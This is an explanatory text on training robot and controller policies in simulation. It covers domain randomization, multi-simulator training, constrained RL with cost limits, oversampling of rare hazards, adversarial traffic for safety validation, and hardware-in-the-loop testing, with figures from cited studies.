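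The best policy for the Rubik's cube completed a full 43-move sequence in two of ten trials when the cube contained sensors, but in none when the policy used cameras alone. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Later methods keep the idea but change how the distribution grows. One of them, DORAEMON, looks for the most spread-out distribution on which the policy still succeeds at a set rate. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to tuning a laser, with the rate set at 50%. Curtis and colleagues' method, GoFlow, uses a neural network to represent the distribution and trains it to

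maximize E[J(π; ξ)] + α × H(p) − β × D(p_old ‖ p)

H is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and D measures how much the distribution has changed since the last update. The constants α and β set their weights. OpenAI's algorithm gave each parameter an independent range, but a neural network can represent dependence between parameters. For the delivery robot, the network could include heavy parcels on gentle slopes and light parcels on steep ones but exclude heavy parcels on steep slopes. Curtis and colleagues report that GoFlow covered more of the parameter space than earlier methods in simulated tests, and they used it to train a real robot arm to insert gears.

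All these methods expand towards conditions the policy can handle, which may not be the conditions it will meet. If the delivery robot can't learn to drive on ice, an automatic method may leave ice out.

### Training in several physics engines at once

Changing a simulator's parameters does not change its equations. Each *physics engine*, the software that calculates motion and contact, handles collisions and divides up time in its own way, and a policy can learn to depend on these details. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained humanoid policies in several simulators at once. The policies had to imitate 14 human motions, and an attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. They tested the policies in MuJoCo, which none had trained in, with no parameter randomization.

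| Training simulators | Success in MuJoCo |
| --- | --- |
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The headline improvement of 52.8% is the difference in percentage points between training in all three simulators and training in IsaacSim alone, the weakest of the three. Compared with IsaacGym alone, the improvement is only 6.4 points. Combining IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than Genesis alone, but scored 40.0% when tested in IsaacGym, where IsaacSim alone scored 14.3% and Genesis alone 4.3%.

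An update took 5.0 seconds with all three simulators and 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone, so a developer using only IsaacGym could run more than twice as many updates in the same time. The extra updates might close a gap of 6.4 points.

Lei and colleagues also compared their approach with parameter randomization, using one motion. Policies trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo tests. Training in both simulators without randomization also gave 10%, but adding Genesis raised success to 100%. They then combined several simulators with parameter randomization and ran the policies on a real Unitree G1. They report that every policy worked but give no success rates, so the evidence of a benefit comes from transfer between simulators.

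### Covering situations

Besides numerical properties like friction and mass, a delivery robot has to deal with kerbs, narrow gates, cyclists and jammed wheels. Developers often create such situations by *procedural generation*, in which a program builds new layouts from rules and random choices. *TerraZero* (2026) does this for driving.

If engineers list ten factors, such as slope, surface, lighting, payload and the number of pedestrians, and give each one five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors occur together in at least one case. There are 45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 pairs of levels, and a single case covers 45 of them, so at least 25 cases are necessary. Known constructions need fewer than 50.

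Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a robot tipping over only when it carries a heavy parcel on a steep slope in a strong side wind. Ten factors have 15,000 such triples, and 45 cases can cover at most 36% of them. Pairwise coverage also misses values between the chosen levels, the order of events, and any factor that isn't on the list, such as the loose cable in Agility's robots.

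Simulated training can run far more cases than a pairwise plan requires. If every level is equally likely, a million random episodes will contain each combination of three factors' levels about 8,000 times, but they have only about a 10% chance of including any particular combination of all ten. Pairwise plans are therefore most useful where each case is expensive, as in real trials or hand-built scenes. But if conditions occur only as often in training as they do in reality, dangerous ones may hardly appear unless the developers oversample them.

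### The number of training environments

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined how many different environments a policy needs by varying the number of road scenes used to train driving policies. Each scene came from nine seconds of recorded traffic, which supplied the map, starting positions and destinations. During training, the policy controlled every road user. In the test, it drove one car through 200 new, highly interactive scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

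| Training scenes | Reached destination without incident | At-fault collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 89.1% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 90.8% | 4.9% |

Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 training scenes. Between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes, the share of successful trips rose by less than two percentage points, and the difference in at-fault collisions was small enough to be chance. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the training scenes are short and contain few interactions, so the policy seldom practises difficult encounters. Adding busier scenes may help more than adding more of the same kind.

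The number of maps is also a poor measure of variety when the traffic on them can vary. One of the most successful driving policies was trained on only eight maps.

### The case for variety over realism

Apple trained that policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that has no camera images and represents vehicles as boxes on a nearly flat map (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). Every driver, cyclist and pedestrian in training ran the same policy, a method called *self-play*, so the traffic became more capable as the policy learned.

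Almost everything else varied. The simulator randomly stretched, skewed and flipped the eight maps, placed up to 150 road users on them, and gave each one random destinations, a size and its own reward weights. Because of these weights, some drove carefully while others ran red lights or occasionally drove against the traffic. The policy received the weights of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others, and had to cope with whatever they did.

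Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without training it on any of them. It beat the best previous system on each, although those systems were specialists. On Waymax, a benchmark that uses recorded road scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

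As with motion-only simulation for Spot, the argument for a simple simulator is that the agent gets more experience in the same time. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-processor machine, for under $8,000 in total, or less than $5 per million kilometres. The policy mastered many of the harder skills, such as merging out of a blocked lane, only after at least 90 million kilometres. If realistic graphics and physics had made the simulator a hundred times slower, the same machine would have covered only 16 million kilometres in that time, and the policy would probably not have learned those skills.

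In a longer test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. All the traffic consisted of copies of the policy set to put safety first, with less random disturbance than in training, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would drive among people. All the tests took place in simulation, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to images, using a simulator that runs more slowly because it renders them.

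Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built on Gigaflow to train policies for real roads, using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. On the main CARLA benchmark, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. This is not a clean test of the approach, because their networks were about a tenth of the size and had at most 630 years of experience instead of 9,500. But some failures came from details of the simulator rather than from scale. It penalized cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. The policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane, and randomizing the timing of the lights did not prevent this.

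Self-play also doesn't teach an agent how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues found that, in ordinary test scenes with recorded human traffic, agents trained only by self-play had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of cases. Penalizing departures from the style of just 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, although the share of cars that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The researchers also point out that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, so its simple world still took careful design.

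### Physics that randomization cannot supply

Sisask and colleagues' early policies took sharp bends at speeds impossible in a real car, because nothing in the simulator limited the tyres' grip. Varying the cars' sizes or the traffic could not have fixed this, since a car without a grip limit never skids, whatever its size. The researchers had to add the limit before they could randomize its value. Wider ranges can't add physics that the equations leave out, which is probably why randomization wasn't enough for the underwater vehicle with the faulty drag model.

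Agility Robotics' *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* describes a similar experience with the humanoid Digit, whose policies walked steadily in simulation but slid around on real floors. The company warns that many varied simulated worlds can still lack something that always happens in the real one, in Digit's case the effects of a toe hitting the ground. Instead of adding a reward to discourage slipping, the engineers spent six months finding the causes: oversimplified collision shapes, errors in how energy passed through the motors and transmissions, and instability in the calculations for the leg linkages. Agility gives no measurements, but reports that a handful of simple rewards was enough after these problems were fixed.

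Randomization can sometimes replace unmodelled physics if it varies the right quantity. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the steering dynamics are more complicated, because they steered too much or too little. The crude factor worked because the missing dynamics mostly changed how strongly the car responded to a command, and a policy can correct for that as it drives.

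Akkaya and colleagues also used random disturbances to represent effects missing from their simulator, but first they made the simulator itself more accurate. They added tendons to the simulated fingers, because the real finger joints bend one after the other and the simulated ones had bent together. They then fitted the joints' movement to recordings of the real hand before training, and found that the more accurate model improved performance significantly.

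## Building hazards, costs and rare events into the environment

A simulator can have accurate physics and wide coverage and still train a dangerous robot. Suppose a child runs out from between two parked vans in front of a delivery robot, and the robot doesn't stop. The simulator may have been unable to produce this event because its pedestrians only walk along the pavement. It may have produced the event but attached no penalty to the collision. Or the event may have occurred very rarely in training.

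| Fault | Another example | Sign of the fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing hazard | Simulated motors never get hot | Engineers can't stage the hazard even by hand | Add the physics or the event |
| Unpenalized hazard | The robot runs over people's feet | Staging the hazard doesn't change the score | Measure a cost and limit it |
| Rare hazard | Black ice under one bridge | The training log contains only a few cases | Oversample the hazard |

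In one real case, a humanoid robot overheated its motors within seconds of starting to run because its training environment had left out overheating. Designers also need to penalize collisions before oversampling them, because extra collisions without a penalty only give the robot more practice at colliding.

### A price or a limit

Subtracting points for a crash may not deter an agent from speeding if crashes are rare, even when the penalty is large. Suppose that speeding saves time worth 0.5 points per trip and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, which carries a 1,000-point penalty. The expected penalty is only 1,000/10,000, or 0.1 points per trip. The agent gains an average of 0.4 points by speeding, so it speeds on every trip.

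A penalty above 5,000 would stop the speeding, since 0.5 divided by 1/10,000 is 5,000. The engineers can't easily find this figure in advance, because it depends on how much time speeding saves and how much danger it adds. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot models safely, avoids fixed penalties because the result is sensitive to a hand-chosen weight, and a policy with a high enough reward can break the intended limit and still score higher overall.

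The alternative is to keep cost separate from reward and set a limit on it. Researchers call the result a *constrained Markov decision process*:

maximize over policies J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, as before. C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit on that cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, C(π) is the chance of a crash per trip, ignoring discounting. With d set at 1 in 100,000, a policy that speeds on every trip exceeds the limit tenfold, so it is ruled out however much time it saves.

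According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the most practical way to train such a policy is often to turn the limit back into a price and let the algorithm adjust that price. The agent maximizes

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

The constant η sets how fast the multiplier adjusts. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the policy stays within it.

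Suppose λ starts at 1,000, η is a million and a slow trip carries no risk of a crash. While the robot speeds, C(π) − d is 0.00009, so λ rises by 90 each round. After 45 rounds it has passed 5,000, and the penalty for speeding outweighs the benefit. The robot slows down, C(π) drops to zero, and λ falls by 10 each round. Once λ is below 5,000, the robot speeds again and λ rises by 90. In the long run the robot speeds in one round out of ten, which brings its average crash rate to exactly 1 in 100,000.

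The example shows two weaknesses of the method. A limit on expected cost still allows some speeding, since a policy that speeds on a random tenth of its trips satisfies the limit. Also, if the engineers stop training in the wrong round, they deploy a robot that speeds every time. They should therefore measure the cost of the final policy rather than rely on the average over training.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used safety benchmark, reports similar swings in practice. The multiplier method spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than a method that keeps each policy update close to the permitted region. Updating the multiplier with a PID controller, which also responds to how the cost is accumulating and changing, reduced the time spent far above the limit.

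Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the cost limit should be zero when a hazard is catastrophic. A positive limit suits battery use or wear, but no number of people run over is acceptable. With a zero limit, the multiplier λ can only rise, because cost can't fall below zero, so the result depends heavily on where λ starts. If it starts too low, the policy may be unsafe, and if it climbs too high, the policy stays overcautious permanently. Their method has no multiplier. Each update must achieve a fixed share (75% in their main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available at that point, and it can use the remaining freedom to increase reward.

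A limit of zero makes sense in a simulation where a good policy can avoid every hazard. Every trip on a real pavement carries some risk, so the robot could meet that limit only by staying in the depot.

### Safety benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium scores reward and cost separately. In its navigation tasks, simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons, and incur costs for entering danger zones, breaking vases or hitting moving objects. In its speed tasks, a robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

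On six speed tasks, Ji and colleagues found that the multiplier method cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with an agent trained on reward alone. Some loss of reward was inevitable because the agent is rewarded for speed, which the limit restricts. The method did less well on the 20 navigation tasks, where it exceeded the cost limit on six and earned, on average, about 36% of the unconstrained agent's reward. In one task, a four-legged robot incurred no cost but earned only 5% of the reward, which suggests that it had learned to avoid cost by doing very little.

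Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a much faster benchmark of the same kind and included the plain penalty for comparison. They tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 settings, and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. These are some of their results:

| Training method | Safe settings | Settings where it had the highest reward of any safe method |
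| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 3 of 24 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 of 24 | 1 |
| Multiplier | 23 of 24 | 2 |
| Penalty that grows while the limit is broken (P3O) | 17 of 24 | 8 |
| Restricted policy updates (FOCOPS) | 20 of 24 | 6 |

The fixed penalty was safe in seven of the eight easiest settings but only two of the eight hardest. A penalty that is large enough when there are few hazards may be too small when there are more, while the multiplier adjusts to the new conditions. The multiplier method earned low rewards, though this may partly reflect how it was tuned. In a box-pushing task, a tighter limit on how much each update could change the policy raised the method's reward from at most 34 to about 81.

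Making an agent safer need not reduce its performance much. In one recorded episode, the agent trained on reward alone went straight through the danger zones and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with a safety limit went around most of the zones and reached 31.

An average cost below 25 can still mean many violations in an episode, so it is a poor measure of safety when even one violation is unacceptable. Wagner and colleagues instead measured the share of episodes without any violations, which was 68% and 66% for their method on the two hardest goal-reaching tasks. The safest competing method reached 88% and 89%, but its average reward was negative. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards in deployment.

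*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) combines constraints with disturbances that engineers can add to a robot's commands, its observations or the forces acting on it. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning broke the constraints less often as training went on, but never matched controllers that started with a rough model of the physics. Adding a *safety layer*, which corrects any action it predicts will break a constraint, closed most of this gap but needed far more data.

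The safety layer is seriously limited because it can handle only one constraint at a time. In a later test of the same software, Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, set limits on both the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the layer broke one limit while correcting for the other. A delivery robot with the same limitation could swerve around a child into the path of a cyclist.

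Training against a hostile opponent also gave mixed results. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, an agent trained against adversarial disturbances to its commands coped well with noisy commands, but less well with a pole of a different length. Glossop found that an ordinary agent withstood sudden, lasting disturbances better overall than two agents with adversarial training. All of these benchmarks run in simulation, so they compare training methods but provide little evidence about how safe a real machine would be.

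### Making rare hazards common

The multiplier depends only on crashes that occur in training. If the speeding robot makes 1,000 trips between updates, about 90% of updates contain no crash, and the multiplier falls even though the robot is breaking the limit. Most of the other updates contain a single crash, which makes the measured rate 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, and the multiplier rises sharply.

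Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as a general problem for machine learning: when only a tiny share of the data carries information about danger, the rest mostly adds noise to each update. They prove that for an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance, discarding the ordinary data cuts the variance of the updates by a factor of at least 100,000, provided that the ordinary data contributes nothing on average and is otherwise as variable as the dangerous data. The first condition doesn't hold for a delivery robot, which needs ordinary trips to learn how to deliver parcels. But Liu and Feng also observe that a system has fewer accidents to learn from as it becomes safer, which applies to any agent.

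The usual remedy is *oversampling*, which means making the hazard more frequent in the simulator than in reality. If a child runs out on 1 trip in 100,000, a million ordinary episodes will contain about ten cases. If the engineers raise the chance to 1 in 100, they get about 10,000. To estimate the real risk, they then multiply each episode by a weight:

w = real probability of the episode / probability of the episode in the simulator

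Episodes with the child get a weight of 0.00001/0.01, or 0.001, and the others get 0.99999/0.99, or about 1.01. *FIRE* (2022), which trains agents to manage computer networks that occasionally fail, uses a similar pair of weights during learning.

Suppose the robot hits the child in 20% of the cases where one runs out, and has no other accidents. A million oversampled episodes will contain about 2,000 collisions. Each is weighted by 0.001, so together they count as two, and the estimated risk is 2 in a million trips. A million ordinary episodes would give the same answer on average, but would contain only about two collisions. The typical error from chance would then be around 70% of the estimate, compared with about 2% for oversampling.

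The engineers can also leave the weights out during training. A collision with the child then counts about 1,000 times as heavily as its real frequency justifies, as if the penalty had risen from 1,000 points to a million. The robot may learn to move very slowly past every parked van. That could be reasonable near a school, but the engineers should choose it deliberately.

Reweighting becomes less reliable when a hazard develops over many steps. If the simulator doubles the probability of each of 20 successive events, the weight for the whole sequence is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) warns that multiplying weights in this way can leave some simulated runs with almost no influence on the result, and smooths the weights to keep learning stable.

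A worse problem arises when nobody knows the true frequency. If a child actually runs out on 1 trip in 10,000, the weight should have been 0.01, and the risk is 20 in a million, not 2. With a limit of 10 in a million, the robot would pass the test even though its actual risk is twice the limit. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by reporting the 20% collision rate separately, since it doesn't depend on how often children run out. They can then calculate that this robot meets the limit only if a child runs out on no more than 1 trip in 20,000. To be 95% confident of that, they would need to record about 60,000 trips without a single case. The 20% figure could also be wrong if simulated children don't run as fast, or from as close, as real ones.

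### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Oversampling one known event is easy, but vehicles on a road can move in far too many combinations to list. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the surrounding traffic to produce the dangerous ones. Most simulated cars drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network made a particular car do something dangerous, such as changing lanes in front of the automated vehicle.

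In a first experiment, the network received a reward of 20 for every crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost none of its data was relevant to crashes. After Feng and colleagues discarded every non-critical step, 99.3% of the total, the network learned to make the traffic cause crashes.

In the main experiment, the traffic received a reward for making the reweighted estimate of the crash rate precise. This is a better objective than causing as many crashes as possible, because a manoeuvre that human drivers practically never make has a weight close to zero, so a crash it causes contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

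In simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the automated vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 in adversarial traffic. After reweighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. Reaching a set level of precision took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but about 91,000 in adversarial traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The method also worked with a second driving system that had not been used to train the adversarial traffic.

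The agreement shows that the statistics are sound, but the "ordinary traffic" was a simulation that Feng and colleagues built from recorded driving. If its drivers are too careful, the adversarial version will reproduce that error faster. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach to other decision problems by treating the environment's randomness as an opponent, and they also report needing orders of magnitude fewer samples.

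These methods estimate risk, but hostile traffic can also be used to train agents. In *PCASim* (2026), a driving agent trained against adversarial cars collided with them less often than an untrained one. This is a weak comparison, since almost any training should beat none. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that adversarial methods often rely on altered starting positions or hand-made objectives, which can make the scenes unnatural. An unconstrained opponent can also ram a car that has no escape, which reintroduces the main weakness of worst-case training.

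### Simulated patients

An automated insulin pump reads a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, so an agent can't learn by trial and error on people. Researchers often train and test these controllers on the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how the body handles meals, glucose and insulin. The simulator includes a population of virtual patients who respond differently to the same dose.

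In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments, including automated control. Such acceptance is unusual for a simulator. Good results in it can justify moving on to human trials but cannot replace them, and the FDA's acceptance does not show that any particular policy is safe.

The first version of the simulator was weakest at low blood sugar, where accuracy mattered most for safety. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) revised how the simulated body uses glucose when blood sugar is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar when it falls too far. An agent trained without these effects would have learned from a body that responds incorrectly to low blood sugar. The equations don't cover events such as a blocked tube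 or a meal that the patient forgets to report, so developers still need to add these to the training.

### Staying where the simulator is accurate

When engineers know that a simulator is wrong in some states and can't correct it, they can treat those states as hazards. In a well-known example from 2022, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to control a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

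"Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning" (Degrave et al., 2022) describes a policy trained in a simulator that predicted the plasma's shape and current well in many conditions but poorly in others. During training, the researchers ended the episode with a large penalty when the plasma entered certain unwanted states, including some that the simulator modeled badly, and the policy learned to avoid them. They also varied uncertain properties of the plasma between episodes. The policy then ran on a real tokamak in Lausanne with no further training, where it produced a range of plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas at once.

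Forbidding states where the engineers expect the simulator to be wrong removes the incentive to exploit those errors. However, some of the forbidden states might have been useful, and the method can't help with errors that nobody has noticed. A strong enough disturbance could also push the real plasma into a forbidden state, where the policy would have had little training.

### Hazards that nobody listed

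All of these methods require someone to have thought of the hazard, or at least of the elements an adversary could combine to create it. Nobody can list every hazard in advance, and Agility's loose cable is a good example.

Accident records are a useful source of hazards because they include events that engineers might never have imagined. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), a vision-language model analyses a traffic scene and identifies a vehicle that could become dangerous. The system then finds a matching case in a database of real crashes and uses it to guide that vehicle's behaviour. But records of crashes between human drivers won't include accidents unique to automated vehicles, for which data is still scarce.

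*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead learns the cost function from human preferences, then trains the policy with a multiplier as usual. This method could catch behaviour that people recognize as dangerous but that no engineer wrote down. It doesn't help with a hazard that never appears in the behaviour they judge.

Engineers can also define costs by outcome instead of cause. A limit on contact force applies to a child, a dog or a falling ladder, so engineers don't have to list each hazard. Similarly, a simulator that sometimes cuts the power to a random joint might have prepared Agility's robots for the loose cable, even if its designers had never thought about cables. Both methods still need a simulator that can produce the relevant forces and falls.

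Some protection can come from the robot's hardware. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot had to pick up objects. The researchers trained the policy in an unmodified simulator with a rigid gripper and added mechanical compliance, or give, only to the real gripper. To imitate a small unexpected error, they raised the table by 6 millimetres, so that the gripper would reach the surface sooner than the policy had been trained for.

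| Gripper | Successful lifts | Safety stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper, in which case safety stops fell from 16 to 5. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Compliance also generally helped in the other tests, which included objects of unfamiliar shapes.

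The soft gripper lowered the simulator's fidelity, because the policy had trained only with a rigid one. The policy still performed better with the soft gripper, which gives a little on contact and so softens collisions whatever their cause, such as a raised table or a misjudged distance. A soft gripper would not help with a dropped glass or a hand in the way of a fast-moving arm.

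## Putting real hardware in the training and testing loop

The soft gripper helped a real robot even though nobody had simulated it. Engineers can also avoid modeling other difficult components by connecting the real ones to the simulator. A real control computer takes as long to run the policy as it will in deployment. Real sensors are noisy, real networks delay each message by a slightly different amount, and real motors warm up as they work. If engineers can run another company's flight control software, they can connect it to the simulator even if its code is secret.

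### The effect of a small delay

Suppose engineers train a drone's controller in a simulator with no delay. On the real drone, the camera, network and computer together take 20 milliseconds to turn an image into a motor command. At 5 metres a second, the drone travels 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 metres in that time, so each command is based on a position 0.1 metres behind the drone's actual one.

A fixed delay is easy to add to the simulator, and a policy can learn to allow for the resulting 10-centimetre error. If the delay varies between 10 and 30 milliseconds, the error varies between 5 and 15 centimetres, so a policy that allows for the average can still be wrong by up to 5 centimetres.

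Delay can also make a controller overshoot. Let x be the drone's distance from its intended line, and suppose the controller steers back at a speed proportional to the distance it last saw:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay and k is the strength of the correction. With no delay, a larger k always brings the drone back faster, so training favours strong corrections. With a delay, the drone overshoots the line if kτ is above 1/e (about 0.37) and never settles if kτ reaches π/2 (about 1.57). A 20-millisecond delay allows a k of up to about 18 per second without overshoot, but a 100-millisecond delay allows only about 3.7.

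*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that trained on 40 to 50 updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in early flight tests. At ten updates a second, a reading can be 100 milliseconds old before the next one arrives.

### From software to the complete machine

Developers usually add real components in stages, so that cheap tests find most of the faults. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, set out such a sequence for satellites. In general terms, it looks like this:

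| Stage | What is real | What is still simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software simulation | Nothing | Everything |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The control computer | Sensors, actuators, the machine's motion and its surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer and some sensors or actuators | The machine's motion and its surroundings |
| Controlled space | A complete machine or a physical stand-in | Usually part of the surroundings |
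| Deployment | Everything | Nothing |

The underwater vehicle's tank trials belong to the fourth stage. For satellites, robot arms can carry mock-ups along the path a simulator calculates. If a metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, an error of 1 centimetre in the arm's position represents 10 metres, and the policy has to cope with that larger error.

Hobbs and colleagues applied most of this sequence to a small satellite. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose where to point a sensor and had to keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before launch, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight with the board that controls the satellite's orientation. They skipped the robot arms because the policy did not process images.

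The processor tests showed that the policy sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software miscalculated some pointing commands. A complete enough software simulation could probably have exposed both faults, so part of the benefit came just from connecting everything. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had in the ground tests, with the largest differences just after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using its actual starting conditions, so it is a check on the simulators and not a forecast.

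Developers can also use a real machine and simulate what it sees. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a real drone first flew with simulated depth images, so it could not hit an obstacle, and then flew among real obstacles. Its success rate was 100% on all three tracks in both set-ups, but its laps took 16% to 23% longer with real obstacles.

### One cycle of an engine rig

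Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, trained an agent on a rig for diesel engine controllers. The rig has a production control unit and a real turbocharger, throttle valves and fuel injectors, but no engine. The agent controls a valve that returns exhaust gas to the cylinders. Returning more gas reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx) but tends to increase soot.

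One cycle works as follows:

1. The simulator calculates the engine's speed, pressures and temperatures, and circuit boards turn them into the signals that real sensors would send.
2. The control unit reads these signals as it would in a car.
3. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent receives measurements such as engine speed and pedal position, and chooses how fast to open or close the valve.
4. The control unit drives the real valve, which moves with its own friction and lag.
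5. The rig measures how the real parts responded, including the throttle's position and the current through the injectors.
6. The simulator uses these measurements to advance the engine to the next moment, and calculates the emissions that determine the reward.

The simulator must finish calculating each step before the time that step represents has passed. If a 1 millisecond step takes 1.2 milliseconds to calculate, the simulated engine runs slowly while the real valve moves at normal speed. The valve then appears 20% faster than it is, and the agent learns to rely on a speed the valve won't have in a car.

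Electrical systems have much tighter deadlines. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a simulation of a power grid in steps of 50 microseconds, or 20,000 steps a second. The researchers had to split the network into parts to reach that speed. They call the test hardware-in-the-loop, although the generators, the inverters and the inverters' controllers were all simulated, so it is worth asking which parts were real when a developer uses the term.

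The policy has to meet the deadline too. To get a controller that ran fast enough, *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) trained a small network to imitate a larger one.

### Training on the engine rig

When Picerno and colleagues moved an agent from software simulation to the rig without further training, it produced 23% less NOx than the production controller but 30% more soot. Further training on the rig did not correct the balance until they changed the weight of NOx in the reward. They then compared agents that had spent different amounts of time in the software simulation:

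| Training cycles in software | Hours on the rig to best result | NOx compared with production controller | Soot compared with production controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 189 | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 25 | 205 | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| 120 | 156 | −2.5% | −5.9% |
| 150 | 32 | −0.1% | −5.8% |
| 180 | 134 | −1.0% | −9.0% |

In the headline result, software training shortened rig training from 189 hours to 32, a factor of 5.9. Including the 40 hours of software training, the whole process was only 2.6 times shorter. The other three pre-trained agents needed between 134 and 205 hours on the rig, and each result comes from a single run, so the 32 hours may have been partly luck. The evidence that pre-training reduced soot is more consistent.

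A later study from the same university, *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026), used an agent to tune a table in a production control unit. The table sets how much air should enter the engine. The agent learned small corrections, and the researchers then wrote these into the table so that the car would not need to run a neural network.

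Training took 2,463 runs of a seven-minute drive, or 295 hours at real-time speed, and another 116 hours of computing. After these 17 days, the best agent scored −570.6 on the reward function, compared with −574.9 for the manufacturer's table. It produced less NOx but more soot, and Kampmeier and colleagues describe the result as about equal to the manufacturer's. The agent had learned a good deal, because they started from a deliberately poor table. They also connected the agent's computer directly to the control unit, which cut communication delays by up to 95% compared with an earlier set-up. A simulator that modelled the old delay would have become inaccurate as soon as the delay changed.

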